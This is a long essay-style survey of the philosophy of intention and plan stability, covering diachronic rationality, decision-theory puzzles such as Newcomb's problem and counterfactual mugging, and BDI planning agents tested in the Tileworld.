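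In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that this does not avoid bootstrapping if rational requirements always come with reasons. As Broome reconstructs the argument, the man would have a reason to either give up the concert or buy a ticket, and would therefore have a reason to do each, including buying the ticket. Broome answers with the example of someone who has good reason not to be hungry this afternoon. She could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself, but this gives her no reason at all to kill herself. The example refutes the inference but doesn't show that people always have a reason to be coherent, a question Broome leaves open.

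Cullity objects that Broome's requirement misses many failures over time. Someone may intend to become an opera singer and know that she needs lessons, but never believe that she must decide on lessons now. She is coherent at every moment, but she never learns to sing. Cullity therefore adds requirements that cover whole periods of time. If she has believed all along that she must choose a means by a certain date, and believes that the date has come, she must have chosen one. She must also try to take it.

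The traveller raises a similar problem. On Monday he could intend to go to Tasmania, and on Tuesday intend to go to Melbourne instead, without ever having incoherent intentions. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, says that Broome's later theory adds only a minimal requirement over time, which counts forgetting an intention as irrational. Altner thinks this cannot explain how a person makes a choice by an act of will when reasons leave it open. He proposes that she should reconsider in light of new information if and only if it would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. If Melbourne and Tasmania are too different to compare, a slightly more expensive flight to Tasmania would not have made Melbourne the better choice, so the traveller should keep to Tasmania. The rule is less helpful to the man with the concert, who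 learns nothing new and already believes that he should stay at home.

The linking principle is not itself a requirement of coherence, as the woman's coherent but unreasonable plan to sue her brother shows. But part of it follows from another requirement that Broome accepts, enkrasia, which is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. If someone makes a plan because she believes she ought to carry it out, and still believes this when the time comes, enkrasia requires her to intend to carry it out then. The traveller never believed that he ought to choose Tasmania over Melbourne, so enkrasia does not require him to go to Tasmania, although going is coherent.

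### Only the reasons for the act

Raz agrees that a person is irrational if she does not intend what she believes is a necessary means to her end. According to Broome, Raz explains this by saying people have reason to be rational agents because of what their rational abilities help them achieve. They need not have a reason to satisfy every requirement of rationality on every occasion. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, summarises the other half of the view, that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to do what would help achieve it. The traveller's reason to book a flight to Tasmania therefore comes from what makes Tasmania worth visiting. The man should not go to the concert, so the music's attractions do not justify buying a ticket.

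Niko Kolodny extended these doubts to coherence in general. He argued that calling someone irrational has force because it appeals to reasons she believes she has. If the traveller thinks he has conclusive reason to book today but doesn't, his critic is only pointing out what follows from his own opinion. Cullity objects that this does not explain the man's second fault, since he never thought he had sufficient reason to go to the concert. T. M. Scanlon held that anyone who adopts a goal must see something in favour of the means to it. Cullity finds this unconvincing because a person can work out how to achieve an end while thinking that it is worthless and that nothing favours the means.

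Cullity's own explanation is closer to Raz's. A footballer who miskicks may still score, but his team-mates can call the kick clumsy because they have good reason to encourage the skills he failed to use. Likewise, the man ends up preparing for his meeting, as he should, but only because he failed to use a generally valuable ability to carry out his intentions. Calling him irrational encourages that ability. This explains his fault even if he had no reason to buy the ticket, and it seems the best account of his case.

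Choices between equally good or incomparable options are harder for Raz. In *On the Normativity of Intentions*, Verbeek considers someone who could reasonably devote himself to either the piano or philosophy and picks the piano. Practising every day now makes sense, but it wouldn't without the project. Verbeek holds that people often do create reasons by intending things. He reports Raz's alternative, which is that you should practise daily if you have taken up the piano, and that this conditional reason exists whatever anyone intends. A simpler reply is that if the man will keep up the piano, practice will help him play it well, just as a map of Tasmania will help a traveller who will be there.

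On Raz's and Kolodny's view, the linking principle holds whenever a person chooses a plan for the reasons that favour the planned act, provided those reasons still hold when she acts. The principle then follows from the reasons for the act. It applies in the Tasmania case because there was always sufficient reason to go there. In the toxin case there is no sufficient reason to drink, and forming the intention to drink does not create one.

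### Intentions without requirements of their own

Tenenbaum defends the most sparing account in *Minimalism about Intention*. He denies that intentions not yet guiding any action create requirements of their own. He thinks the clearest practical incoherence is in action, as when someone adjusts a water pipe with one hand and makes holes in it with the other. Many plans are already actions under way. A woman writing a book over three years must take the necessary steps because she is writing it, and no separate rule about her intention is needed.

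He looks for a period in which an intention might itself be a reason to act. Suppose a woman judges that she should take a holiday in December, finds several cities equally good, decides on Paris, and buys a ticket a few days later. Before she chooses, her judgement already requires her to arrange a holiday somewhere. After she buys the ticket, its cost gives her a reason to go to Paris. The intention itself could matter only in the days between, and she would lose nothing by switching to London then. For the same reason, a driver who planned to take the left fork may turn right on a whim if both roads are equally good. His intention was still useful if it spared him from deliberating with impatient drivers behind him. It could do this because people normally keep their intentions, whether or not they are required to.

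Options that are hard to compare are a more difficult test. In Tenenbaum's example, Larry could become a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father. Neither seems better, and neither would even if one cost 200 dollars more. He chooses football and spends 200 dollars on equipment, then decides the next day to stay at home instead. He has wasted the money, so like the person who ends up with the bruised apple, he has something worse than an option he turned down. Tenenbaum argues that he has still done nothing irrational. Switching ten times would be foolish because it would waste 2,000 dollars, but that doesn't make it irrational to switch once, just as it can be a mistake to accept every drink at a party without being a mistake to accept one.

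Tenenbaum also imagines that Larry mishears a phone call and thinks the team has dropped him. He reasonably gives up football, learns of his mistake a moment later, and then chooses to stay at home. He seems just as foolish as in the earlier case, even though here he had good reason to abandon his intention. This is persuasive evidence against a strict duty to persist, though Larry would still do well to get into the habit of finishing what he has paid for.

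Minimalism gives a less satisfying account of the concert. If the man has done nothing towards going, Tenenbaum would say that knowingly failing to buy a ticket is hard to distinguish from giving up the plan, so it is not a separate fault. If he has set out for the box office and stops at a bar until it closes, he is failing at something he is already doing. It seems odd that his laziness is a fault only once he has left the house.

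The focus on extended action accounts better for a failure that Schwenkler (2024) describes in *How Temptation Works*, drawing on Tenenbaum's later work. A writer decides to finish the next section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He fetches coffee, answers e-mails, reads a chapter and reformats his bibliography. With about twenty minutes left, he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. He has given in to temptation without changing his mind, because his decision didn't settle how many breaks he could take and still finish. Holton's advice not to reconsider would not have helped him. Nor would it help much to say that his decision gave him a reason to write, since each short break still seemed to leave him enough time, and his failure is apparent only when the morning is considered as a whole.

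For Tenenbaum, the linking principle is again a by-product. If a driver was justified in planning to turn left, that justification normally lasts until he reaches the fork, so he is justified in turning left, though he is equally justified in turning right. Tenenbaum doubts that the value of coordination or self-governance could turn this permission into a requirement, because these are ends among others, which can outweigh them. If a friend is waiting on the left-hand road, the driver has a reason to turn left, and its strength depends on how much it matters to meet the friend.

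## Policies chosen before the facts are known

Ann's evaluation of a second beer changes during dinner. Other planners want the same things throughout but learn something between choosing a plan and acting on it. Such a planner can choose a policy in advance, which assigns an act to each situation she might face. She judges the policy by its expected value, given what she knows when she chooses it. Once she is in one of those situations, she can also ask which act is best given what she has since learned.

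The two methods usually lead to the same choice. Suppose a woman decides in the evening to take an umbrella if the morning is wet and to leave it at home if the morning is dry. If she chooses again in the morning, she will do what the policy says, because what she does on a wet morning makes no difference to how she fares on a dry one. The methods can lead to different choices when what happens to her in one situation depends on what she would do in another.

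### The driver in the desert

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add numbers to a case of Parfit's. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him 1,000 dollars on arrival. He cannot make her pay, but he can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For her, being left to die would be as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

Suppose she tells him that she will pay. If she is someone who would pay in the city, he believes her 99 times in 100, and her expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars. If she is someone who would not pay, he believes her 1 time in 100, and her expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. The policy of paying is far better. But once she is in the city, paying costs her 1,000 dollars and gains her nothing.

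Under either of the two most widely held decision theories, she should keep the money. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their expected effects, and paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of them would be. In the desert, news that she would pay would have been a welcome sign of rescue, but in the city she already knows she is safe. If she follows either theory and knows that she does, she cannot honestly tell the driver she will pay, so he leaves her behind.

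Gauthier's farmer was in much the same position, and under Gauthier's test she should pay, because she is better off than if she had given no assurance. A variant of Newcomb's problem has similar payoffs but no assurance. In the original problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she predicts that a man will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always contains $1,000. In Gary Drescher's variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the first only if she expects that the man would leave the $1,000 behind if he saw both boxes full. A man who sees two full boxes can get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking only the first, but people with a policy of taking both will rarely find the first box full.

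The most common view is that he should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this fits badly with the widespread intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, and they suspect people are reacting to how vividly each story describes the money or the danger. But the hitchhiker has told the driver that she will pay, while the man has told the predictor nothing. Someone who thinks assurances matter can treat the two cases differently without being misled by the storytelling.

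Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the 1,000 dollars. Their main argument is that people who leave it end up richer. They also argue that anyone who knew of the game in advance would bind himself to leave it, and that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had. Parfit would reject the last step, since he thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A theory of rational choice has something wrong with it if it leads people to pay to avoid free information, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold. If he could not see the boxes, taking only one would be evidence that it was full, so he would take only one, and the predictor would foresee this and fill it.

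Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, just as a predictor could reward people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet predictor would reward a particular way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes a person will take, however he decides. That makes Newcomb's game fairer. But a causal decision theorist can accept that the game is fair, and that it is better to be someone who takes one box, and still insist that a man looking at two full boxes does better by taking both.

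### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory as an alternative. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the driver has an accurate model of how the hitchhiker decides, his forecast and her later act both depend on the same function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws the case as a diagram in which her decision function determines both. When she imagines refusing to pay, she therefore also imagines the driver expecting her to refuse, so she pays.

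Functional decision theory disregards correlations that do not depend on how the agent decides. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of evidential decision theory will not smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on how she decides.

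The theory has a difficulty that causal decision theory avoids. If a function gives the output "pay" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is necessarily 7,336. Asking what would happen if it gave the output "refuse" therefore means asking about something impossible, and philosophers don't agree on how to answer such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback, but they reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true.

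This helps an agent who has not yet worked out what she will decide, but she still needs to know what else to imagine changing along with her decision. If she has a twin who reasons exactly as she does, she should clearly imagine the twin's decision changing too. It is less clear whether she should imagine a change in the forecast of a driver who may only be reading her face, because his forecast might be more like the lesion than like the other calculator.

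### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The hitchhiker has already benefited when payment is due. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post, removes the benefit. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a woman for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But she first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails. Omega will never return, so if she pays, she loses 100 dollars and gets nothing back.

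Paying fails Gauthier's test, even if we treat her policy as a commitment, because paying leaves her 100 dollars worse off than if she had never had the policy. She can say only that the policy gave her a 50 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, and followers of updateless decision theory pay. Wei Dai proposed the updateless theory in 2009. Its followers choose the policy that is best by the probabilities they had before observing anything, and then do what it prescribes for their situation. A policy can prescribe different acts for heads and tails, so what they see still affects what they do. But seeing tails does not lead them to give the heads outcome less weight when they compare policies.

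This goes beyond treating a decision as the output of a function. Suppose the woman treats her decision that way but first takes it as settled that the coin landed tails. Paying then costs her 100 dollars, and its effect on Omega's prediction is worth nothing to her, because Omega would have used the prediction only on heads. To have a reason to pay, she must also compare the possible outputs as if the coin had not yet been tossed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of functional decision theory that selects whole policies.

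The obvious objection to paying is that the coin has already landed, so there is no longer a 50 per cent chance of a reward. A reader of Nesov's post answered it by imagining that the coin lands heads and Omega announces that it would have paid her if she had been willing to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays on tails, and to be that sort of person, she must pay when tails comes up. A sceptic can agree that being such a person would have been useful but deny that this makes paying rational, as Parfit did with the farmer.

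Meacham (2010) gives a more careful answer in *Binding and Its Consequences*. On his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial degrees of belief. Several people had asked him why she should not go by her current beliefs instead. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever the standard theory recommends, the complaint is circular. If it means what his own theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current beliefs. He thinks we should choose between the theories by how well they match our intuitions about cases. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't help the woman much, since many people find it absurd to pay Omega.

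Another reader offered a more ordinary case, in which a lottery with a 10,000-dollar prize has two tickets left, one of which must win. The sellers come to a woman's house while she is out, and her neighbour buys one of the tickets for her for 100 dollars. The ticket has an expected value of 5,000 dollars, but it loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would repay him, but this gives little support to paying Omega. The neighbour spent his own money on her behalf, and she will probably want his help again, whereas Omega has spent nothing and will not return.

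In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, then pays 10,000 dollars if the woman would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases always end up with 9,900 dollars, and people who would refuse in both always end up with nothing. However, the woman may know that she would decide the same way on heads as on tails. Paying is then good evidence that Omega will reward her, as taking one box is in Newcomb's original problem. In the asymmetrical game, paying on tails is not evidence of any reward.

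### How far back to stand

The calculation that favours paying also depends on the probabilities the woman starts with. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of 0.5 comes from, given that she learned of the toss only from Omega. Before that, she had no particular reason to expect Omega, and she might have met someone else. One reader of Nesov's post invented an alternative, No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega.

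Suppose she was going to meet either Omega or No-mega, and the probability of meeting No-mega was *q*. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *q*) and refusing is worth 10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33 per cent. Some readers replied that she has met Omega, so No-mega no longer matters. An updateless agent cannot say this, because she is not supposed to ignore the possibility of heads because the coin landed tails. She has to argue that No-mega was much less likely than Omega to begin with, and it is hard to see what evidence she could have for that.

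Meacham must also decide which beliefs count as an agent's initial beliefs. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence to the first beliefs she ever had, which he considers an arbitrary choice. He also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. These sets of beliefs can differ, and the best policy may depend on which one is used.

The problem is worse when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega looks up whether the millionth digit of pi is even. An agent who starts out not knowing the digit will adopt a policy of paying, even if she can now check it, while an agent who starts out knowing all of arithmetic will not. The instruction to choose by one's earlier probabilities does not specify how much arithmetic to count as already known.

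### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a puzzle in which a policy also seems reasonable to adopt but not to carry out, though for a different reason. A man driving home from a bar has to leave the motorway at the second exit. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another, so he has to follow the same rule at both.

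Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He leaves at the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and drives past both with probability *p*², so his policy is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Always continuing would be worth only 1.

He sets out with this policy and arrives at an exit. Over many such trips he would reach the first exit every time and the second two thirds of the time, so he gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. He now considers switching to a new probability *q*, for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, *q* is worth 4*q* − 3*q*². If he is at the second, it is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*. Its expected value is

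0.6(4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*q*) = 1.6 + 1.2*q* − 1.8*q*².

His expected payoff from this point is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. So it seems he should switch, although he always knew he would reach an exit and he still wants the same things. Yet as a policy for the whole trip, 1/3 has an expected payoff of only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that when the driver is at one exit, he can choose only what to do there. He must take what he does at the other exit as given, and assume that he continues there with probability 2/3. His options are then worth the following:

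| | Probability | Continue here | Leave here |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is at the first exit | 0.6 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 | 0 |
| He is at the second exit | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected value | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Since the options are equally good, he has no reason to depart from 2/3, and no other probability is stable. If his policy were to continue with a lower probability, continuing would look better than leaving, and if the probability were higher, leaving would look better.

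Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, asked why the driver should treat a change of mind at one exit as a single event, when he will reason in exactly the same circumstances at the other. If he assumes instead that a new rule will apply from now on, the only stable rule is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated before the drive. They concluded that the problem can reasonably be analysed in several ways.

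Their question is a good one, but it also counts against the calculation that led to 1/3. In that calculation, the driver assumed his new rule would govern an exit ahead of him but not one he had already passed, although he would have reasoned identically at both. A functional decision theorist would treat his decision as governing both exits. The rule is then worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as it was at the bar, and 2/3 is again best.

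The answer of Aumann and his colleagues also requires that the driver can choose at random. If he must either always continue or always leave, the better policy is to continue, which is worth 1. When he arrives at an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. If he assumes he will continue at the other exit, leaving here is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he leaves. But if he reasons like this at every exit, he always leaves at the first and gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest in this version. The driver gets the right answer here too if he treats his decision as applying to both exits, because always continuing is worth more than always leaving.

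More recent work often still assumes that the driver controls only the present exit, and treats this assumption as a form of causal decision theory. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game of this general kind has an equilibrium in that sense when players can randomise. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) computes solutions with the same approach, and notes that a team whose members cannot share what they know resembles one decision-maker with a poor memory.

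### Doubting which situation one is in

The driver does not know which exit he has reached. If people facing predictors were similarly unsure where they were, causal decision theorists might also act on the policy that is best in advance. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) examines this idea. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's original problem works by simulating the man, who therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to being the simulation. If he is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If he isn't, it costs him 1,000 dollars. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars, so a causal decision theorist will do it.

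Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors who do not run simulations. They prove that if a predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, there is a way of assigning these beliefs under which causal decision theory permits every policy that is best in advance, though it may permit others too. They also describe cases in which the predictor's behaviour jumps as the agent's policy changes, and show that no reasonable way of assigning the beliefs always works in such cases.

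The same method could give a causal decision theorist a reason to pay Omega. The coin might have landed heads, and the woman might be a simulation that Omega is running to find out what she would do on tails. If she gives this a probability of 0.5 and cares about what the real woman receives, paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars. But if she is certain that the coin landed tails and that she is not a simulation, causal decision theory still gives her no reason to pay.

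### Binding and infinitely many choices

An agent who could bind herself in advance would not need a new theory to follow the best policy. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) that some rational people end up badly off only because they cannot bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden.

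In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking any particular piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece can never turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If she is sure that her present choice will not influence her later ones, causal decision theory requires her to take every piece. She then ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none, or almost 1 by stopping after a hundred.

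If she had to choose all the pieces at once, she could avoid this by picking some large finite number. No number would be best, since one more piece would always be slightly better, but many would be very good. If she chose piece by piece, she could still stop at such a number if she could bind herself to it. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a plan she can revise does not help, because after a million pieces she will still do better to take the next one. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Every adviser gives good advice, but Eve still loses the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues think such agents suffer because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational.

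Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and her success there does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she cannot. Being omniscient would help her too, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice on the ground that she is not omniscient. The defence would work if every theory led to disaster without binding, but an agent who follows Meacham's cohesive theory can stop in time. Being able to bind themselves also doesn't help causal decision theorists in some cases. If Newcomb's predictor made her prediction before the man was born, nothing he does can cause her to fill the box, so he would see no point in binding himself.

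However, Meacham's own theory permits Eve to stop but does not require it. Since no plan is best, it allows any plan that is good enough, and for every piece there is a good enough plan that includes taking it. He notes that the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop at a certain piece if she has planned to stop there. Bratman's account of reconsideration suggests an ordinary reason for her to keep to the plan, because after a million pieces, the next is far too small to be worth the trouble of reconsidering. She would not have that reason if she could think instantly and without effort.

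## Agents built to commit to plans and to reconsider them

An agent with a policy for every situation would never need to think again. In the 1980s, some researchers tried to build machines like this by working out the policies beforehand. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, considered it an open question whether this could work in complex settings. Other researchers gave machines partial plans, like the ones people make, and so had to specify when a machine should keep its plan and when it should reconsider it.

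When Bratman, Israel and Pollack wrote *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), a typical planning program searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, and was designed on the assumption that nothing would change before it carried them out. Decision theory compared options but took the list of options as given. They wanted to combine planning and decision theory in an agent whose surroundings change while it is thinking, and they based its design on Bratman's theory of intention.

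### A design for a planning machine

The design has separate stores for beliefs, desires, adopted plans, and recipes that link actions to their results. Researchers call designs of this kind belief-desire-intention, or BDI, architectures. Suppose an office robot has adopted one plan to obtain a certain book today and another to deliver the post at two o'clock. Its reasoning goes as follows:

1. The means-end reasoner finds that the plan for the book does not include a way of getting it. It proposes borrowing the book from a library across town or buying it from a nearby shop.
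2. The opportunity analyser responds to changes around the robot by proposing options that serve no existing plan. If a fire breaks out, it proposes leaving the building.
3. The compatibility filter compares each option with the robot's plans. The trip to the library would clash with the two o'clock delivery, so the filter discards it. Leaving the building would clash too.
4. The filter override checks whether any incompatible option is important enough to reopen a plan. Escaping a fire is, so the robot will compare leaving with delivering the post. Borrowing the book instead of buying it is not.
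5. The deliberation process weighs the remaining options, and the robot adds its choice to its plans.

The filter has to take less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with actions already planned. They accept that a simple filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that do not. Leaving plans partial also stops the filter from excluding too much. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, because she can pay by card. Her plans conflict only if she also decides to pay for the book in cash.

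When the override reopens a plan, the agent may still decide to keep it. For an option that conflicts with a plan, there are four possible results:

| | Deliberation would favour the new option | Deliberation would favour the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| The override reopens the plan | The agent changes its plan | The agent spends time thinking and keeps its plan |
| The override leaves the plan closed | The agent misses an option it would have chosen | The agent saves time |

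An agent that does not reconsider its plan, like the holidaymaker who keeps her booking, cannot tell whether it has missed something or saved time, but a designer or other observer may be able to. If the override is too sensitive, the agent's plans will not limit its thinking enough, but an override that is not sensitive enough will make the agent ignore changes that matter. The 1988 paper leaves open which conditions the override should contain.

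Engineers were already building related systems. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI architecture was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Such machines may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that a person's intentions direct her attention. A driver who decides to retune the radio may miss her exit, whereas a BDI system's plans need not affect what it notices. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that a designer can treat intentions separately from desires simply because they do different jobs in the machine. This distinction is enough for studying when a machine should keep a plan, but it does not make the machine's behaviour a good guide to human psychology.

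### Conditions for dropping an intention

Other researchers used logic to specify how committed an agent should be. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) defined a persistent goal as one that an agent keeps until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never will. They also allowed a goal to depend on a further reason, so that the agent may drop the goal if it believes the reason no longer holds. A robot fetching beer for its owner could then stop if it had delivered the beer, if it learned that there was none, or if the owner no longer wanted any.

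Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three commitment strategies in 1991:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops an intention if it believes that achieving it is no longer possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while the intended result is still one of its goals.

If the robot learns that there is no beer left, only the blindly committed version keeps looking. If the owner stops wanting beer and the robot gives up the goal of supplying it, the open-minded version goes home, but the single-minded version still buys the beer. None of these strategies covers the holidaymaker who learns of a better cottage. She can still go to the sea and still wants to, so she has to decide whether to compare the two cottages at all.

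Bratman also required a planner's intentions to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) formalize this requirement, representing each intention as an action paired with a time. A set of intentions is coherent if the agent's beliefs leave open the possibility of carrying out all of them on schedule.

Their example is a household robot called Bobby, who has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment but not both. Let pre(food, cook)₀ mean that the conditions are right at time 0 for buying food then and cooking at time 1, and let ◇₀ mean "it is possible at time 0 that". The test gives these results:

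- Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. His beliefs are consistent with ◇₀ pre(food, cook)₀, so his intentions are coherent.
- Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 1. He believes he can afford either but not both, so his beliefs rule out ◇₀ pre(food, equipment)₀. His intentions are incoherent.

A test that looked at each purchase separately would wrongly approve the second pair. The joint test requires only that Bobby not believe he lacks the money, not that he believe he has enough. It is therefore weaker than means-end coherence, and it lets him adopt a plan before he has worked out how to pay for it.

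This permissiveness has an odd result when there is a gap between intended actions. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2. His intentions are coherent if something he could do at time 1 would make both purchases possible. Van Zee and colleagues point out that this action might be robbing a bank. If robbery were the only way to pay for both, Bobby's beliefs and intentions would together imply that he will rob a bank. The test checks only whether the intentions can all be carried out, so a designer would need further rules to exclude means nobody wants the robot to use.

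Van Zee and colleagues also give a rule for revising intentions. If Bobby receives a new intention that is possible given his beliefs, he must adopt it, even if he has to drop all his old ones, but he may not drop more than necessary. If he plans to buy food and then accepts an instruction to buy cleaning equipment, he gives up buying the food. A robot that applied this rule to every order would behave like the one in the story that opens their paper, which stops shopping to clean the house and then stops cleaning the house to clean a car. Van Zee and colleagues avoid this by assuming that another part of the system has already decided whether to accept the new intention. Cariani notes that how to revise a plan is a separate question from when to reconsider it.

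### The Tileworld experiments

Pollack and Ringuette designed the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which researchers began to test when an agent should reconsider its plan. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, around obstacles. It earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which may cover several squares. A filled hole disappears, and new holes can appear elsewhere while the agent is moving. The grid was a simplified version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

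Pollack and Ringuette used an agent based on the 1988 architecture and gave it two possible ways to deliberate. In the simpler one, it chose the hole with the highest score. In the other, it chose the hole with the highest "likely value", which allowed for the work involved:

likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed).

Suppose a 12-point hole is 4 squares away and needs two tiles, each 2 squares from the hole. Its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 4 + 4) = 1. A 6-point hole is 1 square away and needs one tile, which is 1 square from the hole. Its likely value is 6 ÷ (1 + 2) = 2. An agent that looks only at scores heads for the 12-point hole, but one that uses likely values heads for the 6-point hole.

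The override used an even simpler comparison, reopening the agent's choice if a new hole's score exceeded the current target's by more than a fixed number, *v*. With *v* = 5, an agent heading for a 12-point hole ignores a new 15-point hole but deliberates about a 20-point one. It may then keep its original target because the new hole is too far away. Pollack and Ringuette could also make *v* negative, so that the agent would consider holes worth less than its target, or remove the restriction.

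They recognised that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. An agent choosing among a few holes can compare them all almost as easily as it can decide which to compare, so the Tileworld is not a demanding test of whether filtering saves effort. Cariani thinks filtering is more useful for open-ended plans, such as finishing a partly written script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, where a machine cannot rely on computing power alone.

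David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) used a variant of the Tileworld to test how often an agent should reconsider. They replaced the override with a clock. A "cautious" agent reconsidered at every tick, a "bold" agent reconsidered only after completing its current intention, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

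Suppose a hole is 10 steps away, and each step and each round of thinking takes one tick. An agent that thinks once and then walks reaches the hole after 11 ticks, while one that thinks before every step needs 20. If the holes stay where they are, the first agent can fill almost twice as many. But if its target disappears after 3 steps, the first agent wastes the other 7, while the second agent can turn towards another hole at once.

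These results support Bratman's decision to judge habits of reconsideration by their long-run effects. They also show that the same habit can be reasonable in one environment and unreasonable in another, so how stable an agent's plans should be depends on how quickly its world changes. But reconsidering on a fixed schedule is crude. A bold agent may ignore a much better hole right beside it, and a cautious one stops to think even when nothing has happened. The holidaymaker who reconsiders only when storms are forecast avoids both mistakes.

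### Cheap signs that a plan needs another look

An agent could instead estimate whether thinking again is worthwhile. Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons (2004) treated deliberation as an action that an agent can compare with carrying on. In one of their models, which Cariani describes, the agent compares two numbers:

- the distance to the hole it intends to fill
- its average distance from all squares on the grid, divided by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated.

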